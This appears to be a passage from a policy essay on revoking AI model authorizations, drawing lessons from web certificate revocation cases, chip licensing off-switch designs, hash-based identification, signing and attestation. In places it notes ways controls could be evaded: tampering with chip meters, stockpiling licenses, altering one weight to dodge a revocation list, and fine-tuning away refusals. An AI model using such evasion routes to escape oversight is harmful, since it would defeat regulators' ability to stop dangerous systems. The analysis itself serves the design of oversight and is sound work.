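The formula also assumes that the wrong person cannot renew. A thief who has only the bank's key will fail the CA's check of the domain. But the bank's own software may keep the old key when it renews, a mistake that some owners made after Heartbleed. The thief can then use the stolen key with the new certificate, which is easy to get because the bank's server sends it to every visitor.

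Old checks cause a similar problem. A CA may rely on an earlier domain check when it issues a new certificate, and the CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July that a check can currently be reused for 200 days. Someone who passed the check just before selling a domain could in principle obtain a certificate almost 200 days later and use it for another 200. By 2029 the limit will be 10 days for reusing a check and 47 days for a certificate's lifetime, so the worst case will fall from about 400 days to 57. Most of the benefit of a short lifetime depends on what the CA checks at renewal.

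### End dates for AI permits

A regulator can put an end date on an AI authorization just as easily. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits the certificates that outside assessors issue for high-risk AI systems to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and allows extensions only after a reassessment. If a four-year certificate stopped being justified at a random moment, it would have two years left on average, so the end date alone offers little protection.

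Shorter permits would help, but by less than the web's figures suggest. A thief can't renew the bank's certificate. A developer whose model has an undiscovered dangerous capability can renew its permit, and presumably will, until somebody discovers the problem. Expiry therefore cannot shorten the time needed to detect the danger or to decide what to do about it. If *R* now stands for the time left on the permit when the regulator decides, the window becomes

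*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + min(*R*, *t*(distribute) + *t*(enforce))

Suppose researchers need 60 days to find the capability and the regulator needs 10 days to decide. If nobody can enforce an order directly, deployment continues until the permit expires. A 30-day permit has 15 days left on average, so the total is 85 days. A six-day permit reduces the total to 73 days. Renewals would substantially shorten the 60-day search only if they included new tests of the model.

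A regulator does not have to wait for a hosted model's permit to expire, because the operator can switch the model off. Expiry is most useful when an order to stop might never reach the computers running the model, such as when their operators are unknown.

### Chips that need a fresh license

Offline licensing would build expiry into the specialized chips that run AI models. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licenses" for data center chips, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The simplest detailed design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. It needs only an update to the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and works as follows:

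1. The chip starts up and confirms that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, so that the owner cannot load a version without the licensing check.
2. It looks in its memory for a license, a small file that names one chip, has a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles (the basic steps in which a chip works).
3. It checks the regulator's signature, that the license names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than that of any license it has used before.
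4. It records the serial number permanently, so that nobody can use the license twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. It counts the allowance down as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another license.

The chip never needs a network connection, since the owner can request licenses by email and load them by hand. To revoke permission, the regulator stops issuing licenses. In a later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues that this is the only dependable approach, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

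Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An AI chip running at a plausible 1.5 billion cycles a second would use these up in just under eight days of continuous work, close to the life of a short-lived certificate. But a license measured in cycles has no expiry date, so an owner can stockpile licenses. Someone with ten in reserve could keep a chip running for eleven weeks after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie proposes that the regulator grant new licenses only after chips send signed proof that they have used their old ones.

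Physical attacks are harder to prevent because the person the chip is supposed to restrain owns it and can open it, tamper with the meter or try to rewrite the memory that records used licenses. Petrie's 2025 design counters this with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each controls some essential function, such as routing data, and stops working unless it has received its own license. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Each license is also tied to a random number that the circuit has just generated, so an old license won't work.

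Neither design protects against theft or destruction of the regulator's signing key. A thief could issue unlimited licenses, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign.

The idea has commercial precedents. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licenses to unlock certain features of a chip. Those customers have much less reason to attack the lock than someone running a forbidden AI project would. The paper also lists basic open questions, including what the chip should count and how to verify licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips.

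Progress has been slow. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware version could be ready within a year. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed hardware off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough chips have the feature. Chips already sold would remain outside the scheme unless their owners accepted a firmware update.

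The Chip Security Act, a narrower measure that Congress is considering as part of the annual defense bill, would require ways of checking where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could do this, although its trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Knowing a chip's location would help a regulator decide whether to renew its license, but the check would not disable the chip.

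Even if Petrie's license worked perfectly, it would be a blunt way to revoke a model's authorization. It permits a chip to run regardless of the model, so refusing to renew it would also stop every other job on that chip. Licensing particular models would require the chip to prove which model it was running.

### What the renewer must do, and who can refuse

Expiry shifts the burden of acting from the regulator to the permit holder. To revoke a permit, a regulator has to notice a problem, build a case and perhaps defend it in court, while the holder can wait. When a permit expires, the holder has to reapply and show that it still deserves one. This helps a small agency facing a large company, provided that somebody examines the application.

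On the web, certificates are mostly renewed without human review, which isn't needed because software can check control of a domain. Ma and colleagues call automation "a double-edged sword" because it can keep renewing certificates for a domain that the owner is about to sell, when a person would have stopped. An AI regulator that renewed permits every week would also face strong pressure to automate, and an automated check could easily confirm that a company had filed its paperwork without providing any new information about the model.

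*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a scheme meant to make each renewal a fresh decision. In each period, the people whom an AI agent affects spend a special currency to support or oppose it. If the result is favorable, the agent's operator receives a signed license for a limited amount of computing. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total. Five supporters who give 4 units each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 units produces only 36. A separate safety limit overrides the vote.

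Starting an agent requires a wider margin than continuing one, which keeps close votes from repeatedly switching the agent on and off. It also gives a running agent an advantage at every renewal. The designers exclude agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm because they consider a market inappropriate for them, so the scheme does not cover the models a regulator would most want to stop.

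Renewal combines two jobs that would probably be better separated. A simple automatic renewal every few days could confirm only that nobody had withdrawn the authorization, and a full reassessment could take place every few months or after any major change to the model. The web's rules already set separate limits on how long a certificate lasts and how long the domain check behind it remains valid. The danger is that the time between full checks grows unnoticed, which is why the Forum is shortening both limits.

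Missed renewals would hurt honest users. If a license server failed, a hospital could lose its AI system even though no one had revoked its permit. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication or carry the license files in by hand. But this also lets a bad operator continue for days, and any shorter license would give honest operators less time to recover.

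Whoever can refuse renewal also has power over everyone who depends on the chips. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, since many states will not accept hardware that a foreign government can turn off. A website refused by one CA can apply to another, but in Petrie's 2025 design the manufacturer wires the authorizer's public key permanently into the chip, so the owner cannot switch to another authorizer.

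Sharing the power among several governments helps only if they choose the voting rule carefully. If five governments must all sign each license, any one of them can shut the chips down by not signing. If any three signatures are enough, no single government can stop the chips or keep them running, but three acting together could do either.

### When time runs out before a decision

Every deadline needs a rule for what happens if nobody has decided by then. When a permit lapses, the activity stops. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues for the opposite rule when the government examines AI models before release. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy objects that nobody has defined when that period starts, what justifies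 extending it or what happens when it ends. De Mooy writes that the framework should set a maximum period, with "a default to release at expiration". To hold a model back longer, officials would have to invoke a specific legal power and state their reasons.

Both rules are meant to stop one party from winning by delay. In a review before release, the government controls the pace and each week of delay hurts the developer, so a default to release gives officials a reason to finish. Once a permit is in force, the developer profits while a decision is pending, so a default to stop gives the developer a reason to apply early and answer questions.

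The harder case is when a developer applies for renewal on time but the regulator doesn't respond before the permit expires. Stopping the model would punish the developer for the regulator's delay and let officials suspend a model without giving a reason. Letting the old permit continue indefinitely would make the end date meaningless. A single short extension, with a written decision due before it ends, would limit both risks, though someone would still have to decide what happens if the regulator misses that deadline too.

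That choice should depend on whether a mistake can be undone. If a hosted model is released because the government did not respond, and it turns out to be dangerous, the operator can still switch it off. With an open-weight model, people will have copied the weights before anyone can reconsider, so De Mooy's default is much harder to defend for open-weight models.

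## Authorities that delay or refuse to revoke

Certificate authorities have sometimes deliberately missed deadlines for revoking certificates, even though revoking them is quick. In March 2020, Let's Encrypt planned to revoke about three million certificates in the last seven hours before a deadline, according to its *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020). It then chose to leave more than a million of them unrevoked because revoking them might have broken the sites that still used them.

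### Twenty-four hours or five days

The CA/Browser Forum sets the deadline according to the reason for revoking.

| Deadline | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | The site's owner asks, or never authorized the certificate; someone else has the private key or can easily compute it; the CA can no longer rely on its check of the domain |
| Five days, and preferably 24 hours | Someone has misused the certificate; it contains wrong information; the owner has broken the agreement with the CA or lost the legal right to the domain name; the CA broke the rules when issuing it |
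| Seven days | Similar grounds, where the certificate belongs to a CA that another CA has vouched for |

Under the rules, a CA choosing a revocation date should consider the harm to site owners and their visitors, but the date must still fall within the deadline. The deadline applies even to harmless mistakes. If a CA leaves a required link out of a certificate, it has five days to revoke the certificate, even if nobody could exploit the omission.

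### Let's Encrypt in 2020

A domain's owner can publish a CAA record, which names the CAs that may issue certificates for that domain. Let's Encrypt treated a domain check as valid for 30 days, but it had to recheck the CAA records if more than eight hours had passed. On February 29, 2020, its staff found a bug in the rechecking. If a request contained ten domain names that needed rechecking, the software checked one of them ten times and ignored the other nine. The bug had probably been there since July 2019, and it affected 2.6% of the CA's active certificates.

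Few of these certificates were dangerous. The bug could do harm only if an owner forbade Let's Encrypt after passing the domain check and someone then got another certificate within the 30 days. Only 445 of the three million covered a domain whose records forbade Let's Encrypt when staff found the bug.

Let's Encrypt asked browser makers for an exemption (Aas, 2020, *Let's Encrypt: Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug*). Mozilla replied that it grants none. The CA had to decide whether revoking the certificates would do more harm than leaving the people who relied on them at risk, and then explain its decision publicly. Under Mozilla's guidance, it could not defend a decision not to revoke by claiming that the mistake posed no security risk.

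By the deadline on March 5, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56%, and left 1,336,893 in place. It scanned the rest and found about 65% still in use. Let's Encrypt argued that revoking those would have made people less safe, because visitors who met an error page would look up how to get past it. The top search result for Firefox's error message gave instructions for switching off revocation checking, and few people would have switched it back on. The argument is fair, but it applies to any revocation of this size, as Let's Encrypt acknowledged, so accepting it would let a CA avoid the rule by making a big enough mistake.

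Twice a week, Let's Encrypt looked for certificates that their owners had replaced, and revoked them. About 125,000 remained on May 4, compared with the 533,000 it had expected if it only let them expire. None remained after May 29, 85 days past the deadline. The delay could not have lasted much longer, since the certificates were valid for only 90 days. A CA with the same bug today would have less time, because the rules now require revocation within 24 hours after a faulty CAA check.

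### DigiCert in 2024

DigiCert let customers prove control of a domain by adding a record with a random value to the domain name system, but it had left out the required underscore in front of some of these values. *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322* (Rowley, 2024) reports that at 22:36 UTC on July 29, DigiCert told customers it would revoke the 83,267 affected certificates within 24 hours. One customer, Alegeus Technologies, went to court, and at about 19:00 the next day a judge temporarily prohibited the revocation. Within an hour, DigiCert had postponed it to August 3 for all customers.

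The court order concerned one customer's certificates, so it does not explain why DigiCert delayed revoking the rest. DigiCert said that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates in a day. Google's Chrome team agreed that these customers had a real problem. Like Mozilla in 2020, it said that it could not grant exceptions and that the decision was up to the CA. It added that this delay alone would not lead to a penalty.

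DigiCert had been refusing every request for delay, so nobody had recorded which customers had a good case. When it began to allow exceptions, it meant to give extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances, but so many customers claimed exceptions that the staff reviewing the claims could not keep up. On August 1 DigiCert stopped sorting the claims and extended the deadline to August 3 for every customer who had not finished. It revoked the last web certificates on the evening of August 3, almost four days late.

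Many customers had missed the notice, and some mistook the email for phishing. Most customers still replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems could not finish in a day. One participant in the public discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and told customers afterwards, leaving no time for a lawsuit. DigiCert would then have met the deadline, but tens of thousands of certificates would have stopped working without warning.

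### Entrust's repeated delays

Entrust left a link to its policy document out of its extended validation certificates. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), the company learned of this in March 2024 but kept issuing the faulty certificates, declined to revoke the existing ones and proposed changing the rule instead. After strong public criticism, it corrected the new certificates on March 18 and asked customers the next day to replace the old ones.

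By then the five-day deadline had passed. The company's incident report, *Entrust: Delayed revocation of EV TLS certificates with missing cPSuri* (van Brouwershaven, 2024), counts 26,668 certificates in 944 customer accounts. By May 1, just over 55% of them had expired or been revoked. Entrust revoked the last ones in the first week of June, about three months after learning of the problem.

Large companies held many of the certificates that took longest to revoke. When 8,580 were still unrevoked, JPMorgan Chase had 2,798 of them, Delta Air Lines 1,684 and Bank of America 1,446. Entrust gave the same explanation for all 33 organizations on the list, saying that critical infrastructure depended on the certificates and that revoking them on time might cause significant harm. A member of the public found test and development sites among the domain names. Entrust conceded that such sites were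 not critical infrastructure and that it had relied entirely on what its customers told it.

In 2020 Entrust first decided not to revoke a batch of faulty certificates, then revoked them late and promised to meet revocation deadlines in future. In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Mozilla followed in July. Wilson (2024) wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from the ones it had broken. Entrust later sold its public certificate business to another CA, Sectigo.

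### Who pays for a revocation

When a CA revokes certificates, it hurts its own customers, who have to find and replace them at short notice, may lose business while a site is down, and can move to another CA afterwards. The benefit goes to the sites' visitors, who have no contract with the CA and will probably never know that it protected them.

Money can't be the whole explanation, because Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit that issues certificates for free, and it delayed too. Blame probably matters as much. If a CA revokes, sites go down on a known date and everyone knows whose decision it was. If it waits, it adds a small risk that a stranger will be attacked, and few people would trace the attack to the delay.

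Browser makers can change this calculation by threatening to stop trusting the CA. Suppose revoking on time would cost a CA $1 million in lost customers, and losing the browsers' trust would cost it $100 million. If the CA considers only money, it will meet the deadline only if delay raises its chance of losing that trust by more than one percentage point. A single delay may well not raise it that much, given what the Chrome team told DigiCert. The threat is stronger against a CA that is repeatedly late.

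Entrust thought its critics were too strict. *Missing the point*, a message to a mailing list, quotes an Entrust manager as saying that the community "is willing to accept much more harm" than Entrust had thought acceptable. Entrust had a point, since a certificate that lacked a link was unlikely to harm anyone. But a bank that can always get an extension has little reason to automate certificate replacement, so it will be just as slow when someone steals its key. The alternative, judging each customer's excuse on its merits, worked badly in 2024, when DigiCert ran out of time to do so and Entrust didn't try.

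### Penalties that spare existing sites

Browser makers' threat to stop trusting a CA is credible only if they can carry it out. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) argued that some CAs' certificates were in practice "too big to be revoked". Comodo was a large CA at the time, and if browsers had rejected its main certificate, their users could not have made secure connections to a significant part of the internet.

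With Entrust, browser makers avoided this problem by setting cutoff dates. Chrome rejects Entrust certificates issued after November 11, 2024, and Firefox rejects those issued after November 30. Sites with older certificates kept working, and their owners could move to another CA when the certificates expired. At the time, no certificate could last more than 398 days, so by January 2026 Mozilla could remove Entrust from its list of trusted CAs without breaking any sites.

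*The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (Ayer, 2024) found that the cutoff worked less well outside browsers. Much other software uses Mozilla's list of CAs but handles the dates wrongly. Most of it would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, and some would reject old ones as well as new. Ayer also noted that a dishonest CA could get around Firefox's cutoff by backdating a certificate. Chrome uses timestamps from public logs, which are harder for a CA to fake. A cutoff is therefore a way to retire a careless CA gradually. It would not have helped with DigiNotar, because the attackers already had their fraudulent certificates.

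### Reports, plans and rehearsals

The case against Entrust was based on its own incident reports. CAs must report failures on Mozilla's public bug tracker, with a detailed timeline and a full list of the affected certificates (Davidson 2025, *Industry Timelines for Certificate Revocation*). Anyone can then question the CA, and much of the hard questioning of Entrust came from people who did not work for a browser maker.

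Mozilla tightened its own rules in March 2025. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* restates that the revocation deadlines have no exceptions and requires CAs' contracts to oblige customers to cooperate in meeting them. CAs must also warn customers about using public certificates in systems that cannot tolerate prompt revocation. Davidson, writing for DigiCert, says such systems should not use public certificates at all. Their owners can use private certificates, which are not subject to the browser makers' rules.

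Under a 2025 CA/Browser Forum ballot, CAs have also had to declare since December 1, 2025 that they keep a plan for revoking certificates in bulk and test it every year. The plan must set measurable thresholds for activating it, target times for each stage and ways of reaching customers. It must also identify which steps are still manual.

The annual test is weaker than it could have been. Wilson (2024) circulated a draft Mozilla rule in *MRSP 3.0* that would have required CAs to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates a year within five days. The Forum's rule forbids tests on certificates in use and accepts a tabletop discussion. Mozilla aligned its own planning requirements with the Forum's from July 2026 (*Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI*, 2026). A discussion shows whether the CA's staff know what to do, but it doesn't involve customers, and getting them to replace their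 certificates was the slowest part in all three cases.

Automation can help prevent these delays. After the 2020 failure, Let's Encrypt concluded that replacing certificates by hand would never be fast enough, and proposed that CAs warn customers' software directly before revoking. The resulting protocol, ACME Renewal Information, lets a server fetch a new certificate early and automatically. In the discussion of DigiCert's delay, a member of the Chrome team said that few CAs or customers had adopted it.

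A revocation in April 2026 suggests that customers with automated systems can replace certificates quickly. SSL.com, another CA, found that a vendor's software had checked domains in a way that broke the rules. It saw no sign of a wrong result but revoked the certificates anyway. SSL.com had issued all of them through the automated ACME protocol, and its *Compliance Update* (2026) told customers that they could get new ones immediately with no extra steps. The notice doesn't say how many certificates were revoked, so this may have been a much easier job than DigiCert's.

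### When customers depend on an AI model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without advance notice. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Software companies that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface had never lost access. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

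No authority had ordered the first removal, so OpenAI was free to reverse it, and the episode is weak evidence of how it would treat an order. But it does show that a substitute may not satisfy people, since GPT-5 was available as soon as GPT-4o disappeared and customers still persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o.

The US defense department had a different kind of dependence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after a dispute over the terms on which the company would supply AI for military use. The department gave itself up to six months to move to other suppliers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written in about August, says the administration was still fighting over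 the designation in federal courts.

The designation was not strictly a revocation, since Anthropic kept releasing models to the public. But six months is a long time for the department to keep using a supplier it had just declared a risk. The department was, unusually, both the authority and a customer, so an immediate break would have disrupted its own work. A regulator that doesn't use the model would face less disruption, so it might act sooner, and might even act too soon.

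An authority can also be too willing to revoke. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the designation as part of a pattern of using federal power against opponents. Just Security reports speculation that the government also singled out Anthropic with a June 2026 order whose text and reasons it had not published. Browser makers, by contrast, acted against Entrust on the basis of a public record, after the company had spent months answering questions. A similar record for AI would make it harder to revoke a company's authorization out of spite or to delay revoking a favored company's.

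### Whether a model can become too costly to revoke

A widely used model could end up in Comodo's position, with so many hospitals, banks and software companies depending on it that no regulator would dare take it offline. The June 2026 order is only weak evidence against this. The government acted despite the losses to customers, but the public had had Fable 5 for only three days, so few organizations can have built much on it. An order against a model in use for two years would be a much better test.

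The usual reply is that an operator can move a hosted model's users to another model within hours. This is an advantage over the web, where each site's owner has to install a new certificate. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale with requests that Fable 5's cybersecurity filter catches. Computing capacity need not be an obstacle, because shutting down a model frees its servers.

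For a customer that has tested its system with one particular model, though, the switch may be worse than an outage. Suppose a hospital has spent months measuring how often a model makes mistakes summarizing patients' records. It doesn't know the substitute's error rate, even if the substitute scores higher on general tests. If the operator switches models automatically, the hospital keeps getting summaries, but nobody has checked whether they are still safe to use. Such a customer needs the operator to stop the service and notify it, unless it has approved the substitute beforehand.

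Notice gives these customers time to test a substitute, but the model stays in use until the notice period ends. A hospital that needs 42 days for testing would go without a model for six weeks after an emergency order with no notice. Each day of notice would shorten that gap by a day, so the 60 days that Anthropic gives before an ordinary retirement would be enough to avoid it, but would lengthen the exposure window by 60 days. It would make sense to base the notice period on the reason for revoking, as happens with web certificates, with no notice for a model that is helping people build weapons and several weeks for a developer that has filed inadequate paperwork.

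A backup that the hospital has already tested removes most of this conflict. If going without a model costs the hospital $20,000 a day, a sudden revocation costs it $840,000 over the six weeks. If the chance of that is 5% a year, the hospital should be willing to pay up to $42,000 a year to keep a tested backup. The backup also benefits everyone else, because a regulator will hesitate less to revoke a dangerous model if no hospital has to stop work. Hospitals have no reason to pay for that benefit to others, so regulators may have to require backups for critical uses.

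A backup model from the same developer doesn't help if the developer loses its authorization, and a rival's model may have the same fault. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the weaknesses that prompted the government's order were minor and common to other models. If so, switching to a competitor let customers keep working but did little to reduce the danger.

Regulators could also penalize a developer as browser makers penalized Entrust, by refusing to authorize its new models while letting its existing ones keep running. This would suit a developer that repeatedly reports incidents late, but it would not reduce the danger from a model already in service.

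Rehearsals should be easier for AI than for the web. A CA cannot undo a revocation, so a live test forces some customers to replace sound certificates. The operator of a hosted model can send a small share of requests to a substitute model for an hour and then switch back. Customers with critical systems could run on their backup for a day twice a year, on days they choose, to find out what breaks while the original model is still available.

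## What an AI authorization must identify

A cloud platform can't enforce a revocation unless it can tell which of the models on its machines the revocation covers. Browsers can easily match a certificate to a website because the certificate ties one key to named domains, and software can compare both exactly. A bank can rewrite its whole website without getting a new certificate because the certificate doesn't cover the content. A regulator, however, would authorize an AI model because of what the model does, so the authorization has to identify whatever determines that behavior.

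### Four things an authorization could name

An authorization could identify the exact weights file. Software can reduce any file to a short code called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 system. Identical files produce identical hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A regulator could therefore identify an approved model by publishing its hash, without publishing the model.

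A broader authorization could name a model family (an original model and everything people make from it). It could also name the deployed system, which includes the weights, the safeguards, the operator's standing instructions and any tools the model can use, such as a web browser. Or it could name the conditions of access, meaning who may use the model and for what.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a hard case, because they share the same weights but differ in their safeguards and users.

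| What the authorization names | Would one authorization cover both models? | Would a new safety filter need a new authorization? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Yes | No | Ignores the safeguards |
| Model family | Yes | No | Covers later versions that nobody has tested |
| Deployed system | No | Yes, unless the regulator has agreed to the change in advance | Changes often |
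| Conditions of access | No | No | Leaves open which model the users get |

An authorization must identify both the model's weights and who may use the model. If it identified only the weights, Anthropic could get approval for Fable 5 and then offer Mythos 5, which has the same weights, to everyone. An authorization that identified only the users would let Anthropic get approval to serve vetted security teams and later give them an untested model.

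An authorization should probably list the weights, the safeguards and the users separately, because each can fail without the others. A flaw in Fable 5's cybersecurity filter is a reason to suspend Fable 5, but it hardly changes the risk from Mythos 5, whose users work without that filter. A dangerous flaw in the weights is a reason to suspend both models. If one partner lets outsiders use its account, the regulator only needs to end that partner's access. The US order of June 2026 covered both models, although the report that prompted it concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

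### One changed number

If someone changes a single number among the billions in a weights file, the hash changes but the model behaves almost exactly as before. People also alter weights for ordinary reasons. They store each number in 4 bits instead of 16 to cut the memory a model needs to about a quarter, or they train it a little further on their own documents. Even saving the same numbers in another file format produces a new hash.

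How much this matters depends on how platforms use the hashes. If a platform runs only models whose hashes are on an approved list, it will refuse any altered copy, which hurts honest customers who compressed an approved model. If it runs everything except models whose hashes are on a revoked list, anyone can run a revoked model by changing one number in it, so the list would stop only people who weren't trying to evade it.

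Not every altered copy should inherit the original's approval, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests while leaving its skills mostly intact. Compression may matter too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether pairs of services offering nominally the same model at different numerical precision could be told apart from their text alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 1.00 for one model, 0.85 for another and 0.67 for a third. The services in each pair belonged to different providers, so precision may not explain the differences.

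It would be safer for an approval to cover only models with the exact hashes it lists, and for a revocation to cover the original model and everything derived from it. Someone would then have to establish which models were derived from which. A company seeking approval could be required to declare the parent model, but it could lie.

### The same weights behind weaker safeguards

A hash of the model's weights can also stay the same while the risk changes. Before restoring Fable 5 on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The classifier is a separate, smaller AI system, so adding it can make Fable 5 safer and less useful without changing the weights. Checking only the hash would not reveal whether the classifier had been added or removed.

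Tools and instructions also matter. A model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with permission to run code on a company's network. A developer could hash the whole system, including the filters, the instructions, the list of tools and the rules for sending requests to other models, but the hash would change even if someone only corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions.

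### Approving changes in advance

If every change needed a new authorization, a developer that found a flaw in a filter would have to leave it unfixed, or take the model offline, while the regulator reviewed the repair. Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of release, so a 30-day review of each change would be unworkable. But a developer free to make any change without a new authorization could win approval with strict filters and then relax them.

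The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Other significant changes still need a new application. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger another assessment.

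A plan for a model like Fable 5 might let the developer tighten a filter immediately and report the change the same day. It might allow a compressed copy once it passed the original tests, and the copy's hash would then be added to the authorization. Removing a filter, adding a powerful tool or admitting a new group of users would need a new decision.

Such a plan needs measurable limits. Suppose it requires a filter to miss fewer than 1% of attacks of a certain kind. If testers try 300 randomly chosen attacks and the filter blocks them all, they can be about 95% confident that it meets the limit, since a filter that missed 1% would block all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result applies only to attacks like the ones they tried, and an inventive attacker will look for a different kind.

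Small changes can also add up. If the plan lets each update lower a filter's success rate by half a percentage point, ten updates could take it from 99% to 94%, and six times as many attacks would get through. The developer should therefore have to compare each update with the version the regulator approved, rather than with the previous version.

Device makers have an easier task than AI developers. Software that detects bleeding in brain scans has one purpose, and its maker can count the cases it misses. Fable 5 has millions of possible uses, and an update that improves its medical answers might also make it better at a dangerous task that the plan doesn't cover. A change plan is therefore better suited to the filters and tools around a general model than to further training.

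### Signing the weights

Once an authorization names particular weights, a customer needs to know that a downloaded file is the right one. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, adapted Sigstore, a free system for signing software, to do this. It works as follows:

1. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft one, and creates a new pair of keys.
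2. Sigstore's own certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account. It typically lasts ten minutes.
3. The developer hashes the model, signs the hash and submits the signature to a public log.
4. The customer hashes the downloaded copy and checks the result against the signature.

The developer doesn't need the private key after signing, so a thief has little to steal, and the certificate expires after ten minutes, before anyone would need to revoke it. But expiry only prevents new signatures. A signature made within those ten minutes stays valid even if the model later turns out to be dangerous, so a regulator would still need another way to announce that it had revoked the model's authorization.

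Signing a model takes little time. On a large server, the researchers hashed and signed a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) in 1.5 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B, whose files come to about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. A customer checking the signature has to repeat the hashing, using the same method as the signer. The software splits large files into chunks, and a different chunk size gives a different hash.

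The signature shows which account vouched for the file but, as Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge, not what the model does or how the developer made it. An attacker who takes over the account can also sign, and other researchers had found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Few developers sign voluntarily. Fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used an older signing feature. Requiring signatures, as the major Java software library Maven Central does, is probably the only way to get nearly everyone to sign.

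### Attestation from secure hardware

An operator can use attestation to show which model a remote server is running, which a signature can't do. Attestation relies on a protected area inside the processor called a trusted execution environment. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer or regulator compares the report with a list of approved measurements. The report covers the weights only if the measured software checks their hash before loading them.

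*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the machine started with approved software in genuine secure hardware. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how current the list of approved software is. A customer with last month's list would accept a system that the regulator revoked last week, just as a browser with an old revocation list accepts a certificate revoked since the list was issued.

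Attestation can cover safeguards as well as weights, so it is more useful than a signature for telling Fable 5 from Mythos 5. In discussing how it might secure its own servers, Anthropic raises the possibility of "requiring a signature from a safety classifier" before a model can run. Fable 5's servers could then refuse any request the classifier had not approved, and an attestation report could show that this rule was in place when the servers started.

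Secure hardware can now run a model with little loss of output. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of about 1–3% on well-configured AI chips, but 30–40% with standard software. At 3%, an operator with 1,000 chips would need about 31 more to compensate. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low figure, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also cites overheads below 7% for a small model and close to zero for a larger one.

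Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, firmware and resistance to attack, even though the operator has the machine in its own building. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that this kind of attestation is tied to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

An operator could also attest one machine and send customers' requests to another. Customers can prevent this by encrypting their requests so that only the attested machine can read them, but they still learn nothing about the operator's other machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to check a whole site, partly to confirm that it deploys only approved models. Devices attached to the site's network would record traffic, and inspectors would recheck random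 samples of it on isolated computers.

### Testing for a swapped model

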